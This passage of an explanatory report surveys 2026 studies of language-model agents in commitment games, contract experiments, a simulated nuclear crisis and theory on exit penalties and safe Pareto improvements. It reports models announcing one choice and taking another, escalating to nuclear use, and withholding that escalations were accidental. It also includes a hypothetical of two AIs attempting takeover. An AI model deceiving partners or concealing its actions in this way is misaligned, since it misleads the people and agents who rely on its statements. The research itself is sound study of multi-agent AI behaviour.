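Groups of one GPT agent and four Claude agents, or the reverse, did not have this problem. In the first round, about nine in ten agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they all announced the expensive dish and ordered it. Their ratings of each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, although everyone still earned 2, the payoff from mutual selfishness. The ratings tracked whether partners ordered what they had announced. A rival needs this accuracy to predict a partner's order, but accuracy alone does not show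 whether the partner will cooperate.

### A contract compared with a message

If models don't reliably keep their promises, contracts should matter more. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,535 stories about risks such as arms races, election manipulation and unsafe medical trials. Each story is structured as a simple two-player game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken. Without contracts or other added devices, two copies of the same model reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of cases, averaged over 15 models.

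The researchers then added a few sentences to the stories and gave them to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 30B. In the message condition, the model read that the other side had privately said it intended to take the cooperative action. In the contract condition, it read that the other side had signed a binding agreement to take that action, usually with penalties or outside enforcement. Each condition had four wordings.

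The contract raised the share of best total outcomes by only 3 percentage points, the smallest gain from any of the five devices in the study. The theory in the first section helps explain why. A one-sided commitment to cooperate doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in Chicken it can do harm, because the other driver then gains by going straight. It does help when both players want to match each other's choice.

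That is what many of the models did:

| Chicken stories | Both sides go straight |
|---|---|
| No device | 6% |
| Message that the other side will swerve | 26% |
| Contract that binds the other side to swerve | 38% |

Each agent read that the other would swerve, but neither had to. The crashes came from both agents wrongly believing that the other was bound to swerve, so they don't show that a real, one-sided contract would be dangerous in Chicken. If a binding contract made only one driver swerve, the other could safely go straight.

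The result partly supports the leader-follower model. The language models moved in the direction a follower should, and a contract moved them further than a message. But if the two sides' choices were independent, a crash rate of 38% would mean that each went straight only about 62% of the time, whereas a follower that maximised only its own payoff would always go straight. The message accounted for 20 of the 32 percentage points by which the contract raised the crash rate, which is more than one might expect. One reason may be that some wordings gave the sender a good reputation. The test covers only commitments to yield, so it doesn't show whether a model would yield to a rival that had bound itself to go straight, which is the case that matters most for a leader in Chicken.

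The models responded most to a respected mediator's recommendation to cooperate, which bound nobody but raised the share of best outcomes by 31 points. A recommendation doesn't change the payoffs, so it shouldn't affect a purely selfish player in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models may be responding to the moral or social meaning of the text as well as to the incentives it describes. *CoopEval*, by contrast, found both contracts and mediation particularly effective among capable models, according to a later study of finance. One likely reason for the difference is that agents in *CoopEval* could agree on contracts that applied to everyone, whereas the contract in *GT-HARMBENCH* applied only to the other side.

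The wording of the game also had a large effect. In Prisoner's Dilemma stories, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 both cooperated 98% of the time. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs, they never both cooperated. A model's behavior in a bare game is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a promise in a hospital or a negotiation, and vice versa.

### Commitments that software enforces

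In the finance study, *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, September 2026), agents could make binding commitments, and the software blocked any action that would break an active one. The study tested newer models than the other three studies did, including Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen 3.8, two models that the paper labels GPT-sol and GPT-terra, and models from the GLM, DeepSeek and MiniMax families. It tested whether agents make commitments and react to them, but it doesn't show whether these newer models would keep a promise they were free to break.

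The agents faced three situations. In the first, 15 depositors decided over 12 rounds whether to leave their money in a bank that would fail if too many of them withdrew. In the second, eight lenders decided whether to demand repayment or give a borrower more time. In the third, 15 backers decided whether to pledge money to a project that needed 14 pledges to start.

Fu and colleagues compared four sets of rules. Under the first, agents could not communicate or commit. Under the second, the bank, borrower or project founder could pay agents to commit, and nobody who accepted could leave early. Under the third, that same party could ask agents to commit without pay, and those who agreed could leave after one round's notice. Under the fourth, the participants could form their own coalition, which they could also leave with notice but never rejoin.

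The rules also differed in what they let agents see. With paid commitments, the bank chose which offers and acceptances to reveal. Under the unpaid agreements, those who signed could see the total amount committed, and the bank could show it to others. Coalition members could see who belonged and how much each had committed, and they could vote to show outsiders the total. The software certified anything agents disclosed, so agents could hide information but not falsify it.

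Each model played five times under each set of rules. Adding up the results gives these success rates:

| | Bank survives | Borrower pays everyone | Project starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitments | 23% | 17% | 77% |
| Paid, no early exit | 54% | 51% | 97% |
| Unpaid, exit with notice | 71% | 63% | 86% |
| Coalition, exit with notice | 74% | 57% | 86% |

All three kinds of commitment helped, but the most binding kind did best only at getting projects started. Banks used paid offers sparingly because the promised money counted as a debt and weakened the bank that offered it. The four sets of rules differ in payment, exit, visibility and who proposes the commitment, so we can't tell from the comparison how much any one of these mattered.

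Runs also succeeded more often when agents committed funds early. The success rate was 82% when agents committed more than 45% of the funds in the first three rounds, compared with 37% when they committed at most 10%. Part of this gap may reflect differences between models, since a model that readily commits may also be less likely to withdraw.

Agents that had not committed behaved much as followers should when they can see that others will stay. In the bank runs, their average probability of withdrawing stayed near 20% when there was a coalition, but rose towards 53% when there were no commitments. One Claude Sonnet 5 depositor put its chance of withdrawing at 5%, and cited both the certified total of committed deposits and the absence of withdrawals. So agents may have been reacting partly to the bank's better condition, which the commitments had helped bring about.

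Followers' responses also depended heavily on the model. With no commitments, the bank failed in all five runs with Claude Sonnet 5 and all five with GPT-terra. When depositors could form a coalition, the bank survived every run with Claude but still failed every run with GPT-terra. Under each of the other two kinds of commitment, the bank survived two of five runs with GPT-terra. An agent that commits first and counts on others to adapt would need to know how the model it is dealing with responds to the kind of commitment it can make.

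## How do language-model agents act when a move cannot be undone?

When an agent breaks a promise in a repeated game, its partners can usually respond in the next round, but some moves leave no next round. In 2026, researchers tested how language models handle such moves, using simulated nuclear crises and games that end with the first attack. The models differed widely, and the same model could behave very differently when the rules or the story changed.

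### When one attack ends the game

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of a language model play a game with two actions, attacking and doing nothing. The copies chose at the same time, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. The best outcome for an agent was attacking while the other did nothing, then peace, then mutual attack, and the worst was doing nothing while the other attacked. The prompt gave this ranking but no numerical payoffs. A peaceful game stopped after ten periods, but the agents did not know how many periods there would be.

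Three other versions each changed one feature: three copies played, or the agents knew there would be exactly ten periods, or they could send public messages that bound nobody. Each of four models played each version 20 times. The reported results imply that these shares of games ended in an attack:

| | Basic game | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
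| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81% | 100% | 43% |

Of the 52 basic games that ended in an attack, 51 ended in the first period, before either agent had observed the other's behaviour.

Whether an agent should attack first depends on what it expects the other to do. If payoffs add up over the periods, an agent might get 4 for attacking alone, 3 if neither attacks, 2 if both attack and 1 if only the other attacks. When the other attacks now with probability q, attacking now earns 4 − 2q on average. An agent that waits one period and then attacks gets 1 if the other attacks now, and otherwise gets 3 now and at least 2 later. Waiting therefore earns at least 5 − 4q on average, which is better than attacking now when q is below one half.

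Assuming the copies chose independently, each GPT-5 agent attacked in about 78% of first periods. Sonnet agents never attacked in the first period. With these payoffs, GPT-5 has good reason to attack a copy of itself, and Sonnet has good reason to hold back. As in other games with several equilibria, either behaviour can be sensible, depending on what each agent expects the other to do.

The agents' written reasons fit the same pattern. GPT-5 wrote that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", while Sonnet wrote of testing whether the two could establish cooperation. Chupilkin classified 51% of the reasons in the basic game as arguments for cooperating under an unknown horizon, and only 28% as arguments for precaution or pre-emption. However, agents wrote a reason in every period, so a peaceful game produced 20 reasons and a game with an immediate attack only two. Over 80% of the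 reasons came from peaceful games, so these percentages are weak evidence of why agents attacked.

Adding a third agent makes an attack more likely even if no agent becomes more aggressive, because one more agent could start it. If each agent had attacked as often as in the basic game, the share of games ending in an attack would have risen from 65% to about 71%. The share actually rose to 81%, so the agents also seem to have become more willing to attack.

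Letting agents exchange messages reduced attacks, but probably not because of the messages' content. The share of games with a first-period attack fell from 64% to 41%, even though agents could not read each other's messages until later periods. Of the 34 attacks in this version, 33 came in the first period. Knowing that they could communicate may have made the agents expect more cooperation, or the changed prompt may have influenced them in another way.

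One GPT-5 agent proposed that anyone who wanted to end the peace should announce it one period ahead, so that both could attack together. This would prevent surprise attacks if both agents kept to it. But the proposal was not binding, and an agent could still get its best outcome by attacking without warning.

### A known last round

When the agents knew there would be ten periods, all 80 games ended in an attack, 60 of them in the first period. Several agents justified attacking by reasoning backwards from the last period. They argued that both sides should attack in period 10 because there is no future to protect. That leaves no peace to protect in period 9, and so on back to the first period.

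This argument works in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but here it depends on the payoffs, because an attack also ends the game. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, two agents that stay peaceful in period 9 and attack in period 10 get 3 + 2 = 5 each, while an agent that attacks alone in period 9 gets only 4. Peace until the last period is therefore an equilibrium too. If mutual attack were worth −10 instead of 2, the agents' argument would hold, since peace in period 9 would lead to a total of −7. Gemini concluded that attacking from the start was the only rational plan, which doesn't follow from the payoff ranking it received.

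Some models keep cooperating as a game's known end approaches. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. In ten-round cooperation games, where a selfish move doesn't end the game, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round.

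In Affonso's games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 59% of the last rounds, while all of Chupilkin's Sonnet games with a known end finished in an attack. The difference may come from the rules, the model version or the wording. Affonso labelled the options with neutral letters instead of calling one an attack.

Affonso cites last-round cooperation rates of 10% to 20% among people in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Two such people would both cooperate in the last round only 1% to 4% of the time, so we might expect almost every game to end in an attack even between people. Attacking in the first period seems less typical of people, whose cooperation in these games tends to decline over the rounds. The comparison is rough because the games differ. Chupilkin cites two laboratory studies from 2011, one by Dustin Tingley on commitment problems in bargaining and one by Tingley and Barbara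 Walter on whether cheap talk deters, but doesn't compare the models' attack rates with the results of those studies.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied longer conflicts in which agents could escalate gradually. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

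On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation and predicted what the other would do. Each then chose a signal announcing its intentions and an action that didn't have to match it. Neither saw the other's signal or action until both had chosen. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a lead of 5 points won the game.

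Any nuclear-level action, including a threat, carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that made it one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

In 95% of games, at least one side escalated to tactical nuclear use or beyond. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its less extreme choices. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing.

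Nine games had no deadline within the story, and 12 ended after a fixed number of turns, between 12 and 20, which the models knew in advance. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, these were their wins:

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back while its opponents took territory. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of these games, compared with all of the games that had a deadline. In one game with a deadline, Claude led by 3.98 points with one turn left and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

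A scenario about mineral rights resembled the winner-take-all contest in the third section, where an agent that is behind should gamble. Whoever held more territory on turn 15 took everything. Until then, an agent that held back could still escalate later, but on the last turn that option was worth nothing. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn. It wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", used a nuclear weapon and won.

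An agent has less reason to protect a reputation for restraint as the game nears its end. Other agents can penalize it for abandoning restraint only in later turns, so there is no such penalty on the last turn. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it signalled, and predicted restraint just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating strike.

The reversal is unlikely to be chance. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games against other models, all six would have been in deadline games only about 3% of the time. But the deadline games also had different storylines from the games without deadlines, including an imminent nuclear attack and the overthrow of the government. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the storylines from that of the deadlines, but thinks the deadlines explain the change because each model behaved consistently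 across scenarios. An experiment that ran each storyline both with and without a deadline could separate the two effects.

### Why credible threats did not deter

Payne found that opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. For actions at or above the level of tactical nuclear use, the figure is 18% in the main text and 14% in an appendix. Explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that" were little more effective, with opponents backing down after 77 of 285 (27%).

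Payne concludes from this that threats more often provoked counter-escalation than compliance. The figures for explicit threats don't quite show that, because the other 208 cases include opponents that stayed at the same level. Payne also doesn't compare these figures with how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. Threats rarely worked, but they may not have made opponents more likely to escalate.

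Following through on threats didn't make them much more effective. GPT-5.2 made 241 explicit threats and often failed to back them up, while Claude made 34 and was more willing to act on them. Opponents backed down after 27% of GPT-5.2's threats and 29% of Claude's.

Payne also argues that when both sides find each other highly credible, conflict can come faster. The evidence is the three games in which models played themselves:

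| | Mutual credibility | First nuclear-level move | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

In the Claude game, each side believed the other would carry out its threats, and both escalated. Under the rules, a player that held back while its opponent escalated would lose territory, so expecting escalation gave each side a reason to escalate too. One Claude was 3.95 points behind on turn 5. On turn 7 it threatened its opponent's cities, while the opponent made a lesser nuclear threat. The Claude that had been behind won the game.

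But the two GPT-5.2 players also had high credibility, and neither went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. The Gemini players had low credibility and made nuclear-level moves sooner than either other pair. The three games also used different scenarios. The results therefore don't show that credibility itself speeds up conflict. An agent's credibility seems to matter less than what its opponents believe it is committed to. When GPT-5.2 signalled restraint, its opponents believed it and took advantage.

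A commitment deters only when the other side does better by backing down, as in the game of Chicken. In this simulation, a player that backed down usually lost territory and might face further demands, so it could reasonably keep fighting even if it believed the threat.

The players also had no way to bind themselves to a future action, though they could build a reputation. Payne cites work suggesting that automation can make nuclear threats more credible, but players could not automate their threats in the simulation. The simulation is therefore weak evidence against irreversible commitments as a deterrent.

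Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Payne prompted the models to consider disclosing their accidents, but none told its opponent that an escalation was accidental. Opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate aggression. An automatic system like Perimeter could have retaliated against such an accident.

Models behave far more cautiously in plain games of Chicken. Affonso tested 25 models on an ordinary version and one with a larger penalty for colliding. The study's risk-taking index, based on how often a model refused to swerve, was below 0.09 for 20 of them. The main results combine the two versions, so they don't show whether the larger penalty made the models more careful.

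A rival that always insisted could therefore exploit most of these models if they kept yielding. But a collision didn't end the game, so the agents could keep playing after a mistake. They also had a good reason to yield to a driver who insisted, whereas the rules of the nuclear simulation penalized whoever held back.

### An early gamble or more information

None of these experiments gave an agent the full choice analysed in the third section, between taking an irrevocable gamble now and waiting for information while a rival may act first. In Chupilkin's game, attacking is irrevocable, but an agent that waits learns only whether the other agent attacks, not what an attack would be worth.

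Payne's first-strike scenario comes closest to testing a move that cannot be undone. The leaders receive intelligence reports that the opponent is preparing a massive nuclear attack and may launch within hours, or within 12 to 15 turns. They can strike first or wait and watch. Striking first could destroy an opponent that never meant to attack, while waiting could be fatal if the reports are right.

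Gemini launched an all-out attack by turn 4 of one game, arguing that its chance to act first was disappearing. In another game, Claude noted that its intelligence reports had significant gaps and that acting on a false one could cause the war it feared. Claude first returned its forces to their starting positions, then gradually escalated after Gemini de-escalated, and won.

A few games can't show which approach is better, and the briefing strongly favored striking. It said that the side that struck first would probably survive and that failing to strike meant certain destruction. An agent that believed this had no reason to wait. In a better test, researchers would tell agents how likely the warning was to be true and what they could learn by waiting. They would then vary the chance that the rival would act first and check whether agents switched from waiting to striking at roughly the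 right point.

### How much these simulations can tell us

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested models without a live opponent. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, including 76 about escalation, and varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered every prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended one of five actions: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

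The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

These rates may look low beside Payne's results partly because a game gives agents many chances to escalate. An average game in Payne's simulation lasted about 16 turns, or roughly 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision independently had an 8% chance of being a nuclear threat or strike, about 92% of games would include at least one. With a 1.9% chance of nuclear use per decision, about 45% of games would include nuclear use. Repetition could therefore account for much of the nuclear signalling, but probably not for how often the models reached the level of nuclear use. The live opponent, the rules and the prompts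 may account for the rest.

A model's usual answer isn't enough to predict what it will do when a move cannot be undone. Jensen and colleagues ran escalation prompts five times each, with the options in a new random order each time, and found that all five runs agreed on only 43% of the prompts. A model that recommends restraint in four runs out of five might still start a war if it makes the decision only once.

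The answers also depended on details of the scenario. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three models choose nuclear options more often. Payne's prompts used much stronger language. Several included warnings that backing down would lead to disaster, and one included a statement that all options "must be considered" despite the taboo against nuclear weapons. The prompts also assigned personalities, so when a model playing an "unpredictable" leader boasted of being unpredictable, it may just have been following its role.

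Payne replies that the historical framing can't have determined the results, because different models behaved very differently under the same framing. That is a good reason to take the differences between models seriously, but the prompts could still have made all three more aggressive. Jensen and colleagues describe a US–China wargame by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. No human group played Payne's simulation, so we can't tell how people would have responded to its rules and prompts.

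The models also faced no real consequences. Under Payne's rules, a nuclear attack on cities could win the game, and the score did not count deaths. A model that treats the crisis as a game might use weapons it would refuse to use if it believed people would die. Or it might behave more cautiously in a test than in a real system. The models' written reasons, like the written plans in the previous section, can't show which is more likely.

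The results may not carry over to newer models either. Affonso found that cooperation in OpenAI's smallest models fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 to 57% in Gemini 3. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, although the study ran only one trial per condition for the most advanced models. Updating an agent's underlying model could therefore make the agent much more or less willing to make an irreversible move, even if its instructions stay the same.

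## Can a commitment stay credible and still allow correction?

In the gambling version of Chicken, no exit fee could both convince B and let A escape a bad prize. But when a mistake would be far worse than an ordinary clash, a finite exit fee can hold an agent to its commitment under pressure and still let it leave in a disaster.

### An exit fee that only a disaster justifies

In ordinary Chicken, insisting alone earns 4, yielding to a driver who insists earns 1, and a collision is worth −10. Suppose A commits to insisting but can withdraw for a fee of 20 once B has chosen. If B also insists, withdrawing would leave A with −19, which is worse than a collision, so A keeps insisting. If a collision turns out to be worth −100, A withdraws. Any fee between 11 and 101 would lead A to make the same choices.

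How far B can exploit this depends on what it knows when it chooses. If B already knows that a collision would be that bad, it can insist, and A will pay the fee and yield. B then gets 4 and A gets −19. If B always knows the stakes in advance, A does better by committing than by playing the random equilibrium only when the chance of high stakes is below about 9%. But if B has to choose without knowing, insisting gets it 4 when the stakes are high and −10 when they aren't, so it should yield unless it thinks high stakes are more than 79% likely.

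B may also be able to make a collision worse for A. If B knows the fee, it can work out how much harm to threaten, because A will withdraw from any collision worth less than −19. An irreversible commitment doesn't have this weakness, because A gets a payoff of 4 against a rival that sees the commitment and responds sensibly, however bad a collision would be.

The exit helps when B insists anyway, for example because both drivers committed before seeing each other's commitment. Suppose withdrawing lowers a driver's payoff by 20 and a collision gives each driver −100. Without an exit, they would collide. With one, each would still prefer the other to withdraw, so they are playing Chicken again. If both choose at random, each holds firm about 21% of the time and they collide about 4.6% of the time. Each then gets about −18 on average instead of −100.

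### Contracts with a price for leaving

Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, studied contracts between software agents that either party can leave by paying the other a penalty agreed in advance. They introduced the idea in 1996 in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*.

With an exit penalty, each agent decides for itself when leaving is worth the price, and nobody has to verify its reasons. The alternative is a contract that lists what each party must do in every possible future event. Sandholm and Lesser saw three problems with such a contract: the parties may not know what could happen, the list grows very quickly as events combine, and a party may lie about an event that only it observes.

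In one model, two risk-neutral agents agree on a price for a task, and either may later receive a better offer from someone else. Both know how likely the various offers are, and one agent's offers don't depend on the other's.

Suppose a client will later be able to get a job done elsewhere for either 4 or 16, with equal probability, and a contractor can always earn 11 elsewhere. The client would pay at most 10 for a fully binding contract, so they can't agree on one. But they could set a price of 13 and let the client leave for a penalty of 1. If the outside price is 16, the client stays and pays 13. If it is 4, the client leaves and pays 5 in total. On average, the client pays 9 instead of 10, and the contractor earns 12.5 instead of 11.

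An exit penalty may keep two agents in a contract that both would gain by leaving. Suppose each has an outside offer worth 5 more than the contract, both know this, and the penalty is 3. An agent that leaves alone gains 2, while the one that stays gains 8, because it collects the penalty and can still take its own offer. If both leave at once, the penalties cancel out and each gains 5. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each leaves 40% of the time, so 36% of the time neither leaves.

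Sandholm and Lesser proved that exit penalties raise both parties' expected payoffs despite this reluctance, and can make deals possible that full commitment rules out. In *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts*, Sandholm and Zhou (1999) found that all the procedures for leaving they compared produce the same total expected benefit if the parties choose the best price and penalties for each. This no longer holds if the agents aren't risk-neutral. These results are mathematical, not experimental.

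The penalty in these contracts compensates the party that loses the deal. In Chicken, paying the penalty to the rival would backfire. If A's fee of 20 went to B, B would get 24 by making A withdraw, and would have even more reason to raise the stakes. So an agent that backs up a threat with a fee should make it payable to someone other than its rival.

The agent and whoever holds the fee might still agree to cancel it. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (1992) analyses firms that use debt to commit themselves to aggressive output. It shows that renegotiation may undermine the commitment when everyone has the same information, but generally doesn't when some parties know more than others. It also proves that some debt contracts keep their commitment value even if they can be renegotiated.

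### Committing a little at a time

An agent can also limit its regret by committing to less at first. *The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty* (Ruble, 2016) models a firm that makes a small binding investment early and decides on the rest later.

In a scaled-up version of Ruble's example, two firms sell the same product at a price of 100 minus the total number of units. Capacity costs 50 per unit now and will later cost either 10 or 90, with equal probability. One firm can buy some capacity now and more later, while its rival must buy all of its capacity at one time.

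A firm that bought all its capacity now would choose 25 units and earn 312.5 on average. If both firms waited, each would earn about 455.6 on average, because they could produce a lot when capacity is cheap and little when it is expensive. A firm that can split its purchase does best to buy 5 units now. If the cost falls to 10, it expands to 30 units, the same amount it would have chosen after waiting. If the cost rises to 90, it stays at 5, and its rival produces 2.5 units instead of 3.3. Across both cases, the firm that splits its purchase earns 456.25 on average.

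Committing in stages is therefore much better than committing to everything at once, but only about 0.15% better than waiting. The first step has to be small to preserve flexibility, so it has little effect on the rival. Building on Maggi's work, Ruble shows that some early commitment is still worthwhile as long as capacity can't become too expensive for anyone to use.

When the cost changes continuously, Ruble finds that the leader buys just enough capacity to keep its rival undecided about entering, then completes its investment once the cost has fallen further. This strategy depends on the rival being unable to invest in stages, and it fails if the first firm to enter can cheaply shut the other out. In Dewit and Leahy's model, where both firms can settle the size of their investment later, each has more reason to start early.

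Ruble uses the model to reinterpret a famous irreversible commitment, Hernán Cortés's destruction of his own ships before he marched on Mexico. Cortés had learned a great deal before he gave up the option of retreat. In the several months since landing, he had formed an alliance with the Totonacs, met Aztec envoys and begun to found a colony, and some of his men had plotted to take a ship back to Cuba.

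The working paper is purely theoretical. Staging also requires a commitment that the agent can divide, which is possible when a firm buys factory capacity a fifth at a time but not when a driver insists on using a bridge.

### A delay before the commitment binds

Under a proposal called the boomerang protocol, agents make commitments through a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, that records when each commitment was published. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay. Before the delay ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment, and reveals it afterwards. An agent can make its decision depend on another agent's only if its own commitment becomes final after the other's.

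Suppose A publishes a commitment to insist, and B does the same a second later, before seeing A's. B can submit the decision "withdraw if A keeps its commitment, and otherwise keep mine". B then gets 1 if A keeps its commitment and 4 if A withdraws, the best it can do in each case. A can predict this, so it keeps its commitment and gets 4. The drivers avoid a collision even though both originally committed to insisting.

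Decisions about whether to withdraw must stay secret until the deadline. If an agent could prove earlier that it would not withdraw, its commitment would already be binding. The protocol therefore lets anyone who learns a decision before the deadline cancel the commitment.

The delay also gives agents time to find a better deal. In the proposal's example, the driver who insists gets 10, the one who yields gets −20, and a crash gives each of them −100. The second driver offers a deal in which both stop, he publicly admits defeat and he pays the first driver 1. This would give her 11 and him −1. Another rule lets her withdraw her commitment on the condition that he follows through.

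The protocol creates a new race to publish first. In our version of Chicken, the first agent to publish gets 4 and the second gets 1, so each has a reason to publish before it has thought carefully. This race is less dangerous than the original one because a clash no longer has to end in a collision. But an agent that finds a mistake in its commitment may keep it anyway, because it loses its place if it withdraws the commitment and publishes a better one.

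Agents might also race to submit their sealed decisions, since a very early submission suggests that the agent won't withdraw. The proposed fix is to ban early submissions. A harder problem is that an agent could hand its decision to a trusted proxy or bind itself outside the system. The protocol therefore works only if other ways of committing are less convenient or less credible. The proposal includes worked examples but no proof or experiment.

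### Keeping the demand and softening the clash

An agent can also keep its demand and change what happens if the demand clashes with another. This is the idea behind safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced with a story about two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country appoints a delegate to decide whether to demand the desert or refrain. If both countries send armies, the payoffs are:

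| | B demands | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **A refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries were unarmed, the payoffs would be the same, except that each would get 1 instead of −3 if both made demands. But an armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both normally arm.

The countries can do better by instructing their delegates to leave the armies at home but treat a clash as if it were still worth −3. Each country's instructions apply only if the other country gives the same ones. The delegates now face the same table as before, so they should make the same choices. But when both demand the desert, there is no war and each country gets 1. In the equilibrium where the delegates choose at random, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, and the instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

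The argument assumes only that delegates never choose strictly dominated actions, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and in how they scale the payoffs. The countries don't have to agree on who deserves the desert or predict what their delegates will do. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that these instructions work under those assumptions. They also proved that finding such improvements is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient method for every game.

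The second assumption is doubtful for current language models. Cobben and colleagues found that models can behave very differently when the story around the payoffs is removed, even though the payoffs stay the same. Delegates built on such models might demand more when told that no army is involved, even if their instructions keep the payoffs the same.

### Renegotiation and surrogate goals

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies the idea to programs that can read each other's code. A renegotiation program first checks whether its opponent is also willing to renegotiate. If so, it works out what would happen if both followed their original strategies. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, each follows its original strategy.

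The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. A demands a 50% share whatever happens. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. These demands add up to 130%, so B triggers the device. With renegotiation programs, both make the same demands, but each also proposes that if the demands clash, they both attempt to take over without using the device. The proposals match, so they still fight but avoid the worst outcome.

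DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about what players believe, each player does at least as well by being willing to renegotiate. They also proved that such players can guarantee themselves the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player could do better without another doing worse. In their example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting between two people. One slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 and 3, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both people get nothing. If they renegotiate, they can move to the third slot, which gives each person the guaranteed payoff of 1.

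This guarantee can be weak. If an efficient outcome could give one side everything, the other side's guaranteed payoff is zero. In a dispute over how to divide a fixed resource, the guarantee may therefore rule out only outcomes worse than getting nothing, such as those a doomsday device might cause.

A surrogate goal is meant to redirect threats towards something harmless. Suppose B threatens to destroy A's factory unless A pays. A could design its successor to care as much about a worthless digital file as about the factory, and to be equally likely to pay whichever one B threatens. If deleting the file is slightly easier for B than attacking the factory, B will prefer to threaten the file. B can demand as much as before, but if the successor refuses to pay, A keeps its factory.

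B must be able to verify that the successor cares about the file, and the successor must not become more willing to refuse. Researchers have made theoretical arguments for surrogate goals, but the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda reports no tests with AI agents.

### Games played with tokens

Renegotiation programs and surrogate goals both require agents to inspect how their rivals make decisions. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for improvements that others can check afterwards from what the players did. In one design, the players write down symbolic choices, reveal them at the same time, and then act according to a table they agreed on in advance. A court or the threat of a bad reputation could enforce the agreement.

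Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, allow the players to make payments too. They use a version of Chicken in which the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would normally never do this. But conceding creates a larger total payoff, which the players can share:

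| What the players choose | Ordinary game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Neither dares | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each token payoff is half the ordinary one plus 2.5, so the players have the same incentives as before. If only the first dares, the second concedes and receives a payment of 3. If both dare, a lottery makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise. Both players do at least as well in every row, but some risk of a crash remains.

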